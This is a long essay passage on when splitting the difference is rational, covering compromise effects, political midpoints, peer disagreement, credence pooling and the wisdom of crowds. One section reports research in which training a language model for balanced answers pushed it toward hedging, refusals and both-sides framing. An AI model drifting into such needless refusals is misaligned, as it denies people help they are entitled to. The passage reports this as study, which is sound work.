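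The other failure, a contrast effect, shows that an added option can change a choice without putting anything in the middle. In an experiment that the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer describe, Stanford undergraduates had to advise a professor who claimed that her university had denied her tenure because she was a woman. One settlement offered an affirmative action plan for her department, with no money and no admission of wrongdoing. The other offered a public admission and $45,000. Half of the students given these two offers chose the second. Another group also had a third offer, an admission plus a $35,000 donation to the professor's favourite charity. This was plainly worse than the second offer, since she could take the $45,000, give $35,000 away and keep the rest. But adding it raised the share choosing the second offer to 76%.

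Some changes of this kind are not mistakes. After the Detroit riot of 1967, a policeman stood trial for killing a young man at the Algiers Motel. The judge told the jurors to convict him of first-degree murder or acquit him, and they acquitted. The psychologist Neil Vidmar later gave mock jurors a case modelled on the trial. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim*, a follow-up study, reports that 54% of them acquitted when the only other choice was first-degree murder, but only 8% did when they could also choose verdicts in between.

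This change is far larger than most compromise effects, but it is easier to defend. A juror who believed the policeman was guilty of manslaughter had to acquit him when murder was the only other choice, but could convict him once manslaughter was available, without changing their view of the case. The new verdicts took votes from the extremes, as we would expect if some jurors thought the truth lay in between. In Kelman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a verdict that had been available all along gained support because of its position in the list.

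Experienced judges are not immune to irrelevant endpoints either. Bordalo and colleagues describe a study in which Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges what they would award a man whom a delivery truck had put in a wheelchair. Judges who heard nothing else awarded $1.25 million on average. Others first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all of them rejected the motion, as they should have, but they went on to award an average of only $882,000. They had rejected the low figure and still moved towards it. (Litigants and negotiators can exploit this on purpose.)

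Later work suggests that the compromise effect is real and fairly general. Trueblood (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found the effect when people were asked to pick the largest of several rectangles, even though that task has a right answer and doesn't depend on taste. In *Controlling for the Compromise Effect*, 550 participants chose between gambles on long lists, and their appetite for risk appeared to change when the researchers changed which gambles were in the middle. These studies used different tasks, so they don't directly confirm the result about homicide verdicts.

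### Where the political centre is

The political centre moves when the parties do, though people who distrust both parties often call their own views centrist as if the centre were fixed. One way to track it in the United States is with Voteview, a database that scores every member of Congress by how they vote. Members who usually vote together get similar scores, on a scale from roughly −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

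In 2022 the Pew Research Center published party averages from these scores. Between 1971–72 and 2021–22, the average for Democrats in the House of Representatives went from about −0.31 to −0.38, and the average for House Republicans went from 0.25 to 0.51. The midpoint between the parties therefore moved right, from −0.03 to about 0.07, which is more than the Democrats' average moved. A representative who was exactly halfway between the parties in 1972 and still voted the same way in 2022 would have ended up slightly on the Democrats' side of the midpoint.

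These scores can't show that the parties' views on any particular issue moved in this way. They reflect who votes with whom, and members of Congress vote only on what their leaders bring to the floor. If both parties came to accept a policy that both had once opposed, they would stop fighting over it and the scores might hardly change. Comparing 1972 with 2022 also requires linking the two periods through members who served in several Congresses and assuming that those members' views stayed fairly steady. Roll-call scores also don't measure which party was nearer the truth.

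Surveys of voters can give a different picture. Pew has asked Americans for decades whether immigrants strengthen the country with their hard work and talents or burden it by taking jobs, housing and health care. In 1994, 32% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans, including people who leaned towards each party, said that immigrants strengthen the country. By 2017, the share saying so had risen by 52 points among Democrats, to 84%, and by 12 points among Republicans, to 42%. The midpoint between the parties had risen from 31% to 63%.

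This is only one question, it covers a different period from the roll-call scores, and it measures how many people in each party hold a view, not how strongly they hold it. But it shows how easily two people could disagree about which party has abandoned the centre. One could cite votes in Congress and blame the Republicans, while the other cites opinion on immigration and blames the Democrats, and each would be describing a real change. Neither change is evidence of whether immigrants strengthen the country. That depends on such things as wages, taxes and crime, which a centrist would be ignoring if she updated her answer every few years to stay in the middle.

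### Neutral in sixteen languages

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in text written by language models. They prompted 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration and public transport. On each topic, every model wrote passages for one side, passages against it, and passages meant to be neutral. The researchers then used the partisan passages to make a scale and measured where the neutral ones fell on it.

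The neutral passages fell at different points depending on the language of the prompt. Of the variation that the researchers could trace to the model, the language or the topic, language accounted for 62% and the choice of model for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so shifting all the Thai answers in one direction, for example, would not correct the problem.

The systematic part was small, however. About 88% of the variation was between passages from the same model on the same topic in the same language, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. The researchers also translated their prompts only once, so they can't fully separate the effect of a language from that of their translation. And because each model supplied its own endpoints in each language, a neutral passage could shift on the scale only because the partisan passages had changed.

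Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, made a midpoint the goal. They had one model write a left-leaning and a right-leaning text on each topic, and they rewarded the model they were training for answers balanced between the two. This sort of reward alone pushed the model towards hedging, refusals and both-sides framing, so they also rewarded helpful answers. The combination made the model treat the two sides more consistently, but the balance point still depended on the two starting texts.

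### The centre as a convention

Someone who favours splitting the difference could accept all this and reply that they never treated the midpoint as evidence of anything. They want a rule for treating people fairly, and a somewhat arbitrary rule can still serve that purpose. Two friends who live in different towns might agree to meet halfway. Halfway by distance may be a different place from halfway by travelling time, and neither is the true halfway point. But once they pick one, they can stop arguing about who travels further.

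This seems largely right. A midpoint is easy to check, and nobody has to trust the person in charge. A public broadcaster that gives each candidate ten minutes doesn't have to judge the merits of their policies. If it allotted airtime by merit, many people would suspect it of cheating.

The convention works best when people choose the scale and the endpoints before they know whom the choice will help. If the legislators had agreed to measure gallons per mile before either party named a figure, 16 miles per gallon would have been a fair compromise. If they choose afterwards, the party that asked for 40 will argue for miles per gallon because it gives a higher midpoint, and the other party will argue for gallons per mile.

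People can also forget that an equal split is a convention. Viewers who watch two candidates speak for ten minutes each may conclude that the candidates' claims about unemployment are about equally reliable. But the broadcaster gave them equal time because both were standing for election, and would have done so even if one had made up every number.

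## The restaurant bill: when equals should split the difference

Sometimes, though, two people who disagree are equally reliable, and both know it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines five friends at a restaurant who agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them, here called Maya and Tom, work out the shares in their heads. Maya gets $43 and Tom gets $45.

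They have done this many times and nearly always agree. When they don't, each turns out to be right about half the time. Tonight neither is tired, neither has drunk more than the other, and both feel as sure of their sums as usual. This makes them epistemic peers. Christensen thinks both should end up giving the two answers roughly equal credence, so Maya should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45, and Tom should do the reverse.

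Here they split the difference in how confident they are in each answer, not in the answers themselves. Neither has any reason to think the share is $44, because nobody's arithmetic supports it. If they can't find a calculator, everyone could put in $45. At worst the group will overpay by $10 in total, while paying $43 each might leave the restaurant $10 short.

Before dinner, Maya would have said that she and Tom were equally likely to be wrong if she got $43 and he got $45. She knew then that in any such dispute, each of them would have a calculation they found convincing. Now that she has done the sum, she may feel that Tom must have slipped and that she has good reason not to budge, but she had already allowed for having a convincing calculation of her own.

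### A share larger than the whole bill

Suppose instead that Tom says $450, which is more than the whole table owes. Maya can keep nearly all her confidence in $43, as almost everyone agrees. This is awkward for Christensen because Maya's natural reply, that a share can't be more than the whole bill, looks like using her own side of the dispute to dismiss Tom's.

Maya's being extremely sure that the share isn't $450 doesn't explain this by itself. Christensen describes a lottery with a million tickets, each printed with three numbers that add up to its entry number. Maya adds up the numbers on Tom's ticket, checks the newspaper and finds that he has lost. Then Tom does the same sum and announces that he has won. If he isn't joking, Maya should become far less sure that the ticket lost, even though the odds against its winning were about a million to one at the start.

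The two cases differ in how Maya and Tom reached their answers. With the lottery ticket, both relied on mental addition, and either could have slipped. With the restaurant bill, Maya has also compared the share with the total, a check that hardly ever goes wrong, and Tom evidently hasn't. She would have rejected $450 for the same reason if she had come up with it herself, so her reason for doubting Tom's answer doesn't depend on its being his.

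### The equal weight view

Christensen holds a form of the equal weight view, which Elga (2006) also defends in *Reflection and Disagreement*. On this view, you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. You have to judge whether someone is a peer on grounds independent of the dispute, setting aside your own reasoning about the question and the fact that the other person reached a different answer. Maya can consider Tom's record at past dinners, or whether he has drunk a bottle of wine, but she can't count his answer of $45 against him.

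Many disagreements fail this test for good reason. If a friend insists that her child is the best violinist in the school, you can discount her opinion because parents tend to overrate their children, which you would know without having heard this child play. Christensen's *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (2011) defends the independence requirement against the charge that it has unwelcome consequences.

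Elga states the view in terms of probability. Your confidence that you are right should equal the confidence you would have had beforehand that you would be right, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you would have expected to be right in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements. Then on a hot day you should be 80% confident that you are right. Elga treats absurd answers in the same way. In his version of the dinner, the two answers are $28 and $280. You would have expected in advance that a friend whose answer struck you as insane would probably be wrong. But if your friend finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has lost about half of such disputes in the past, you are back to 50%. (In *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, Bogardus accepts equal weight but finds both Christensen's and Elga's explanations of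 such cases wanting.)

Elga's main argument is that favouring yourself would lead to an absurd result. Imagine that you and a friend judge a long series of close horse races, and nobody tells you who won. If you could be 70% confident of being right in every disagreement, then after a hundred disagreements you could conclude that you had been right in about seventy of them, and so were the better judge, without having checked a single result.

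One objection is that reasonable people can read the same evidence differently, so each can keep their own opinion and respect the other's. This has little appeal for sums, but more for difficult judgments. Christensen imagines two doctors who have studied the same patient and favour different diagnoses, because one cares more about a simple explanation and the other about fitting all the data. Each is 65% confident in their own diagnosis. The first doctor's diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment. It would be strange for her to admit that her colleague's opinion is just as well supported as her own and then order the treatment anyway. Christensen thinks she must either find some fault in how her colleague weighed the evidence or move towards his view.

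### Does the original evidence still count?

Thomas Kelly, the best-known opponent of equal weight, was uncompromising at first. In Kelly (2006), *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, he argued that once you have examined the evidence thoroughly, the mere fact that a peer disagrees does not tend to undermine your view, because what matters is who has read the evidence correctly.

Christensen answers with a case with more diners. Suppose Maya gets $43 and seventeen other diners, all expert mental calculators, get $45. If only the numbers on the bill mattered, Maya could ignore all seventeen whenever her answer was right, but doing so would be grossly irrational even then.

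Kelly came to accept something close to this. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), he imagines a mathematician who has proved a famous conjecture. She shows the proof to one colleague after another, and each independently tells her that it doesn't work. She should lose confidence, even though the proof is sound. If the whole profession's verdict should lower her confidence, the first colleague's should have lowered it at least a little.

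But he still rejects equal weight. Suppose two peers study the same large body of evidence about a hypothesis, and one comes away with a credence of 0.8 and the other with 0.2. On the equal weight view, as Kelly understands it, both should move to 0.5, whatever the evidence was. Now suppose the evidence makes the hypothesis unlikely, and 0.2 was the right response to it. After comparing notes, the peers still have all that evidence, plus two new facts: one of them thinks the hypothesis likely, and the other thinks it unlikely. The two opinions are about equally strong and point in opposite directions. It would be odd if adding them made the original evidence irrelevant.

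Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, on which the reasonable credence depends on both the first-order evidence and the higher-order evidence that other people's opinions provide. In this example, both peers should end up with a credence between 0.2 and 0.5. As more peers independently form opinions, those opinions count for more and the first-order evidence for less. The $450 share is also an easy case for this view, because the total printed on the bill is such strong evidence that Tom's opinion hardly matters.

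In his most troubling example, two peers look at evidence that supports a credence of only 0.3, and both misread it badly. One arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9, so they split the difference and settle on 0.8. On the equal weight view, their confidence is now reasonable, even though neither was justified in being so confident before they met and they have since only gone over the same weak evidence together.

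The best reply for equal weight is that people can't tell from the inside whether they are the one who got it right. Christensen gives an example much like that of the pilot Aisha, in which a doctor works out a patient's dose and then learns that someone has slipped her a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such calculations. She must have the dose checked, even if she is among the 1% who don't make mistakes. Maya is in a similar but less extreme position.

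Kelly thinks this gives too little weight to understanding. He argues that people who correctly recognise what their evidence supports usually have better grounds for trusting their judgment than people who mistakenly think they recognise it, even if both feel equally sure. He also points out that Elga's argument about the horse races assumes a fixed level of confidence for every disagreement. On the total evidence view, the right level varies, since you should sometimes conclude that you probably made the mistake.

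Kelly's view is very plausible as an assessment of two people by someone who knows the answer, but it isn't much use as advice to Maya. On his view, she should move a little if she added correctly and a lot if she didn't, but whether she added correctly is what she wants to know. His view is more useful when peers can inspect each other's reasoning. If Maya and Tom write out their sums and she sees that he forgot to carry a 1, nobody thinks she should keep giving $45 half her confidence. A defender of equal weight can agree, since the missing 1 is new evidence about who made the mistake.

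### Why equal weight need not mean averaging

Kelly, like many others, takes equal weight to mean that two people should average their credences. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, think this is a mistake. For them, a rule treats two people equally if swapping their credences wouldn't change the result. Averaging passes that test, but so do other rules.

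Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have an infection. One doctor sees only a blood test and becomes 60% confident that the patient has it. Another sees only an X-ray and becomes 80% confident. Together, the results should make both doctors more than 80% confident, because two separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion should support it more strongly than either does alone. Averaging their estimates to 70% would make the second doctor less sure because of a blood test that also pointed towards an infection.

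The simplest way to combine them is with odds. A credence of 60% is odds of 3 to 2, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Since the doctors began at even odds, the blood test must have multiplied the odds of infection by 1.5 and the X-ray must have multiplied them by 4. Suppose the two tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether the patient is infected, learning one result doesn't help us predict the other. Then someone who learns both results should multiply the starting odds by both numbers, which gives 6 to 1, or about 86%.

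In general, if the two credences are *p* and *q*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and *q*/(1 − *q*). Multiplying them gives *pq* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). To turn odds back into a probability, we divide the first number by the sum of the two:

combined credence = *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

For the two doctors, this is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), which is again about 86%. Easwaran and colleagues call their rule Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If one person is at 80% and the other at 20%, Upco gives 50%, as averaging does. Philosophers have mostly discussed symmetrical cases like this, which may be why so many took equal weight and averaging to be the same thing.

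The formula assumes a starting credence of 50%, and a different starting point can change the result dramatically. Suppose 90% of patients with these symptoms have the infection. Then a doctor who is 60% confident and one who is 80% confident must both have seen evidence against it. *Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson, 2021) derives a version of the rule for any starting credence, which gives 40% here. Both doctors think the patient probably has the infection, but their combined evidence suggests that he probably doesn't.

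### When a second opinion adds nothing

The combined figure also depends on the doctors having seen different evidence. If both looked at the same X-ray and each became 80% confident for the same reason, the second opinion would add nothing, and raising the confidence to 94% would count the same X-ray twice.

Weatherson shows how this works by degrees. Carmen has an urn of 50 marbles, half of them white, and secretly marks one. She puts the marked marble in a jar with nine others and shows the jar to an expert. If seven of the ten are white, the expert's credence that the marked marble is white should be 70%. Carmen then replaces anywhere from none to all nine of the unmarked marbles with others from the urn and shows the jar to a second expert, who also counts seven white ones. If she replaced none, a listener who hears both experts should stay at 70%. If she replaced all nine, the listener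 should go up to about 84%. The more marbles she replaces, the further the second opinion should move the listener.

People who share all their evidence can still strengthen each other's opinions. Maya and Tom are looking at the same restaurant bill, but if both got $43, each should become more confident, because they would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Easwaran and colleagues take a similar example from a later paper of Christensen's, in which two doctors calculate a dose separately. One is 97% confident of her answer, and the other is 96% confident of the same answer. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence, while the multiplicative rule raises it to more than 99.8%. The doctors' chances of error must be independent, which is possible even when they work from the same chart.

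This makes Kelly's case of the two peers who misread the evidence more worrying. If they treat their errors as independent, they should move from 0.7 and 0.9 to about 0.95, not 0.8. A defender of equal weight has to say that this is reasonable if they had good grounds to think themselves reliable and independent, and that they were just unlucky. That is hard to believe about two people. It is easier to believe about fifty, and Kelly himself accepts that many generally reliable peers who independently make the same mistake can end up reasonably believing the conclusion it leads to.

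### What is wrong with averaging, and what geometric pooling repairs

Besides never letting agreement strengthen anyone's opinion, averaging has the formal fault that its result depends on the order in which you meet people. Suppose your credence is 0.3 and you have two peers, one at 0.5 and one at 0.8. If you average with the first and then the second, you end up at 0.6. In the reverse order you end up at 0.525, and if you meet them together, at about 0.533. You could avoid this by keeping count of everyone whose opinion you have already included, but few people could do that for all their beliefs. The multiplicative rule gives about 0.63 in any order, because the order in which you multiply numbers doesn't change the result.

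A more serious fault is that averaging clashes with the ordinary way of updating on new evidence. The same opinions and evidence can give different answers depending on whether people average or update first. Easwaran and colleagues illustrate this with two coins. Two friends agree that the flips are independent, but one gives each coin a 1/3 chance of landing heads and the other gives each a 2/3 chance. If the first coin lands heads and they *then* average their credences about the second, they get 1/2. If they instead average before the first flip, their shared credence is 5/18 that both coins will land heads and 4/18 that the first will land heads and the second tails. When the first coin lands heads, their credence that the second will too becomes 5/9.

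The answer 5/9 has some merit. If you don't know which friend is right about the coins, a head is some evidence for the friend who expected heads, so that friend's opinion should now count for more. But people who give each other exactly half the weight every time they compare opinions can't make this adjustment. Writers on the subject had noticed this conflict by 1985, and Jehle and Fitelson returned to it in 2009 when they asked what the equal weight view amounts to.

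Geometric pooling fixes this fault by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds instead of averaging their credences. The same kind of mean would have let the carpenter, the painter and the manager agree on a box. New evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same factor, so it multiplies the geometric mean by that factor too. They therefore get the same answer whether they pool before or after learning the evidence, which in the coin example is 1/2.

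But a geometric mean still falls between the numbers it averages. For the doctors at 60% and 80% it gives about 71%, and for two doctors at 80% it gives 80%, however different their evidence. Weatherson thinks this is the most pressing objection to pooling of either kind. He suggests a rule of thumb that blends the geometric and multiplicative answers according to how much of the evidence is independent. For the doctors at 60% and 80%, the blend would be about 78% if half of their evidence were independent.

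These rules are shortcuts for people who can't work out what another person's opinion is worth as evidence. In some cases they work very well. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), when the opinions are about an objective chance, multiplying them effectively adds the other person's evidence to your own, even if you never hear what that evidence was.

### Political opponents as peers

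Splitting the difference with your peers may seem to require giving up most of your political convictions, since intelligent and well-informed people reject them. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness and thinks the equal weight view avoids it.

His example is Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Ann considers Beth thoughtful, honest and well informed. But they have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and what part rights play in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to be the one who is wrong about it. She doesn't consider Beth a peer on this subject, so she needn't give their opinions equal weight. Maya has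 no such reason to discount Tom's answer, because nothing else they disagree about bears on his arithmetic.

An obvious objection is that Ann is marking Beth down for disagreeing with her. If Ann can't use her views on abortion to judge Beth's reliability, perhaps she can't use her views on souls either, and should set aside the whole cluster of questions before asking who is more likely to be right about them. Elga replies that her question would then have no answer. Ann would have set aside so much of her moral and political outlook that she would have no definite opinion about how good Beth is at moral questions, so she couldn't use the equal weight view to reach a verdict.

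This doesn't by itself justify Ann in staying confident. If she has no independent reason to count Beth as an equal, she has none to count her as an inferior either, so the answer depends on what she should do by default. She can stay confident if she has to move only when she has independent grounds for thinking Beth equally reliable, but she must become less confident if she may stay put only when she has independent grounds for thinking Beth *less* reliable. Christensen leans towards the second, more demanding rule. He says that people who want to remain confident against apparent peers need a reason independent of the dispute, and he thinks persistent disagreement in politics, religion and philosophy is a sign that conditions for finding the truth in those fields are poor.

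Elga knows his view can sound like advice to listen only to people who already agree with you. He answers that everyone should hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view concerns only how much the bare fact of disagreement should count. He adds that few people disagree about everything. If Ann and Beth shared most of their political outlook and differed only over abortion and a few related questions, Ann might have to count Beth as a peer and move her opinion a long way toward Beth's. He thinks most of us defer to others much less than we should.

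Elga doesn't discuss a further danger. If the people Ann counts as peers mostly share her outlook, they will mostly agree with her, and she may take their agreement as strong confirmation. Suppose Ann and four friends are each 80% confident of something. If they started at even odds and formed their opinions independently, the combined odds are 1,024 to 1. If all five got the opinion from the same podcast, the odds are still 4 to 1. Kelly gives an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Nearly all philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. It would be a mistake to treat each philosopher's opinion as independent evidence.

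Hrishikesh Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, raises a different problem for committed partisans. In the United States, someone's opinion on abortion is a good guide to their opinions on gun control, taxes and climate change, although these questions seem to have little to do with one another. If Ann accepts her party's whole package and thinks she is justified, she must think that her side is reliable on all these questions and that the other side is reliably *wrong* about them. That is much stranger than thinking the other side ignorant, because people who guessed at yes-or-no questions would be right about half the time. Being wrong about nearly all of them needs some explanation, and Joshi argues that it is hard to find a psychologically plausible one that covers so many unrelated subjects.

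A partisan could answer that the questions are related. Distrust of government, for example, might affect someone's views on both guns and taxes, and people who rely on one bad news source may get many separate facts wrong. Such answers will work for some of a party's positions, but they need to be more specific than the claim that the other side is foolish or selfish. It is hard to see how selfishness would lead someone to the wrong conclusion about when a fetus acquires moral status.

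Joshi's argument also limits how far Ann can use Elga's. Beth's belief in souls bears on abortion, so if Ann has good reason to think that belief false, she has some reason to discount Beth's opinion about abortion. Beth's opinion about capital gains tax doesn't bear on abortion, so Ann can't add it to the errors she counts against Beth just because the two opinions usually come from the same party.

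## Guessing the weight of an ox: when averaging estimates works

Maya and Tom had no reason to think the share was $44, because people who add up a bill either get it right or make a mistake. But people who judge a weight by eye are nearly always a little wrong, some too high and some too low, so the average of their guesses can be more accurate than almost any single guess.

The best-known example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence for a card on which to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards afterwards. In *Vox Populi* (1907), he explained that he discarded 13 defective or illegible cards and put the other 787 in order. The middle guess, or median, was 1,207 pounds, and the dressed ox weighed 1,198. He thought this "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than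 one might have expected.

Both figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that the median was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. Galton had miscopied the weight in his draft, and when he tried to fix the arithmetic he changed the wrong number. The median was therefore 11 pounds too high, not 9. When a reader asked for the mean, Galton replied that it was 1,197 pounds, exactly what the ox weighed. He never knew they matched, because he still believed the weight was 1,198.

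One competitor guessed 1,197 pounds and won, so the mean only tied for first place. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* overstates the result when it says the median was better than every individual guess. The mean's accuracy is still impressive, since nobody could have picked out the winning card in advance and about half of the guesses missed by 35 pounds or more.

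Some contemporaries doubted that the result had much to do with democracy. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that the guessers were experts. Galton answered that there were too many competitors for most to be experts, that some guesses were wildly off, and that people who know little about horses still bet on races. He admitted that he had no facts to test this, and suggested that future cards include the guesser's occupation.

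### The identity behind the result

A short piece of algebra explains how a crowd can do so much better than its members. Call the true value *t*, each guess *x*, and the mean of the guesses *m*. The error of any guess has two parts, its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Squaring both sides gives:

(*x* − *t*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)²

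Now average this over all the guesses. The middle term disappears, because the distances above the mean cancel the distances below it. The average of (*x* − *m*)² is the variance, the usual measure of how spread out the guesses are. Rearranging what is left gives:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues call this the diversity prediction theorem in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the guessers. By this measure, using the average is at least as good as you would expect picking a guesser at random to be.

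This holds for any set of numbers, however people came up with them, so it can't show that the average is near the truth. If there are no gods, Hector's squared error is 144 and Xena's is 0, which averages 72. The variance of their answers is 36, so the squared error of Janus's answer is 72 − 36 = 36. That is lower than their average squared error, but his answer is still off by six.

The identity also doesn't guarantee that the average will beat most of the guessers. Lorenz and colleagues asked students in Zurich for the population density of Switzerland, which is 184 people per square kilometre. The mean of their first guesses was 2,644, because a few enormous guesses raised it. Over six such questions, the mean was closer to the truth than a student's own first guess only 21% of the time. The geometric mean was closer 77% of the time. It suits questions like these because the students,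 like the engineers judging the dam, tended to be off by a multiplicative factor.

(Galton credited the sixpenny fee with deterring practical jokers. In Zurich, where guessing was free, the researchers had to discard four guesses from students who had typed in huge numbers for fun.)

### Bracketing

Whether averaging two guesses helps depends on whether the true value lies between them. Suppose the true value is 100. If two people guess 80 and 110, they miss by 20 and 10, but their average of 95 misses by only 5. If they guess 110 and 130 instead, their average of 120 misses by 20, while the better guess misses by only 10.

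But for the second pair, the midpoint does no worse on average than choosing one of the guesses at random. A random choice would miss by 10 half the time and by 30 half the time, for an average of 20, the same as the midpoint's error. For the first pair, a random choice would miss by 15 on average, three times the midpoint's error. So if you can't tell who is better, averaging does as well as choosing at random when both guesses fall on the same side of the truth, and better when they don't.

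Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, found in four experiments that people often saw nothing to gain from averaging, because they expected the midpoint of two estimates to miss by as much as a typical judge does. People made this mistake whether they reasoned from summary figures, from particular estimates or in the abstract. They made it less often when the judges' estimates fell on either side of the truth more often, or when this was easier to see.

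For *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), Mannes, Soll and Larrick told 96 adults about five people who forecast attendance at a film series and missed by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people respectively. Asked what error to expect from averaging all five forecasts, 67 of the participants said 30. That would be right only if all five always erred in the same direction. Whenever some guess too high and others too low, the error of the averaged forecast is smaller than the average of the individual errors.

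People also make too little use of averaging when they take advice. In experiments on advice-taking, participants estimate something, see another person's estimate, and may then revise their own. On average they move about 30% of the way towards the advice, but much of that movement comes from people who pick one estimate and ignore the other, rather than from cautious compromise. Mannes and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Soll and Larrick in which participants kept their own answer 36% of the time and adopted the adviser's 10% of the time. They moved between 40% and 60% of the way towards the advice only 17.5% of the time.

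People often fail to average estimates partly because one of the estimates is their own. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they had received the same feedback about everyone's accuracy.

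### When to choose one adviser

Averaging two opinions is a poor choice if one adviser is much better than the other and you can tell which. Mannes and colleagues give the example of a cardiac arrest in a restaurant, where the other diners should ask for a doctor rather than take a straw poll. The same was true of Anna and Ben, since Anna had read the timetable.

According to *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Soll and Larrick's 2009 model compares averaging two people's estimates with choosing one of them, based on how far the two differ in ability, how likely you are to detect the difference, and how much their judgments overlap. Choosing is better only under demanding conditions. Suppose one judge typically misses by 10 and another by 20, and that their errors are independent and as likely to be high as low. Their expected squared errors are 100 and 400, while the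 average of their guesses has an expected squared error of (100 + 400)/4, or 125.

The better judge alone is therefore slightly better than the average. But if you pick the wrong judge one time in five, your expected squared error is 160. Choosing one judge beats averaging only if you pick correctly more than about 92% of the time, even though one judge is twice as accurate as the other.

Track records can mislead as well. In January 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn as the most accurate of about 50 economists over the previous six months. Over the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

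As a compromise, Mannes and colleagues recommend ranking the judges by past accuracy and averaging the estimates of the top few. They tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. Averaging the top three to six judges consistently beat relying on the top one, and did at least as well as averaging everybody. Their later paper, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), used simulations and 90 data sets, and found that five judges were enough in a wide range of settings. It is easier to identify some of the better judges than the best one, and averaging five estimates still allows errors to cancel.

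### Shared bias and copying

Yaniv (2012) divides an estimate into the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Averaging shrinks the random error but can't remove a bias that everyone shares. If people guess 30 too low on average, with a typical scatter of 40, the average of 100 independent guesses will have a scatter of only 4 but will still be about 30 too low.

The Zurich students had this problem with the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. It is 734 kilometres, and their median guess was 300. More students would not have helped much. A better remedy is to find people who make different mistakes, or to have people approach the question in different ways. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* found that crowds split evenly between intuition and analysis were more accurate than crowds that all used intuition or all used analysis.

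Copying is a subtler problem. Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students into groups of twelve and had them answer each question five times. Before answering again, the students saw the others' guesses or the average guess for some questions, and nothing for the rest. When they saw what others had said, their guesses converged, but the group became hardly any more accurate. The truth tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, yet the students became more confident.

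Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that the individual students' guesses had improved. Both sides can be right, because the average squared error of the guesses equals the squared error of their average plus their variance. If copying reduces the variance without changing the group's average, the individual guesses become more accurate on average, but the group's average does not.

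Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepts this but worries about the outsider who consults the group. Experts who have influenced one another may still differ a little, and they will all sound confident. The outsider may then make Janus's mistake and conclude that "the truth must lie somewhere in between" when it lies outside the experts' range.

Discussing a question can improve estimates more than copying other people's answers does. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, had undergraduates answer 16 questions, discuss each one online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and answer again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16. Students who answered twice on their own did not improve on any.

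These scores measure individual accuracy, though, which can rise just because people move towards the middle of their group. Discussion also did not reduce some shared errors. When the students estimated the share of Americans who paid no income tax in 2009 because their income was too low, they were typically off by about 30 percentage points before and after they talked.

Later work suggests that social influence helps in some cases and not in others. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with equal influence when the first guesses were more evenly spread, but when those guesses included a few wild overestimates, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because this kept the wild guesses from dominating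 the average. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, which collected over 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions, found that social influence could lead to herding and make the crowd less accurate.

### Why averaged forecasts are often too timid

Averages of yes-or-no forecasts tend to be too cautious. If forecasters each say 70% for different reasons, their combined forecast should be above 70%, as with the two doctors who had different test results, but their average is still 70%.

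Baron, Mellers and others pointed out in 2014 that careless errors also pull the average towards 50%, because someone whose forecast should be 95% can err much further down than up.

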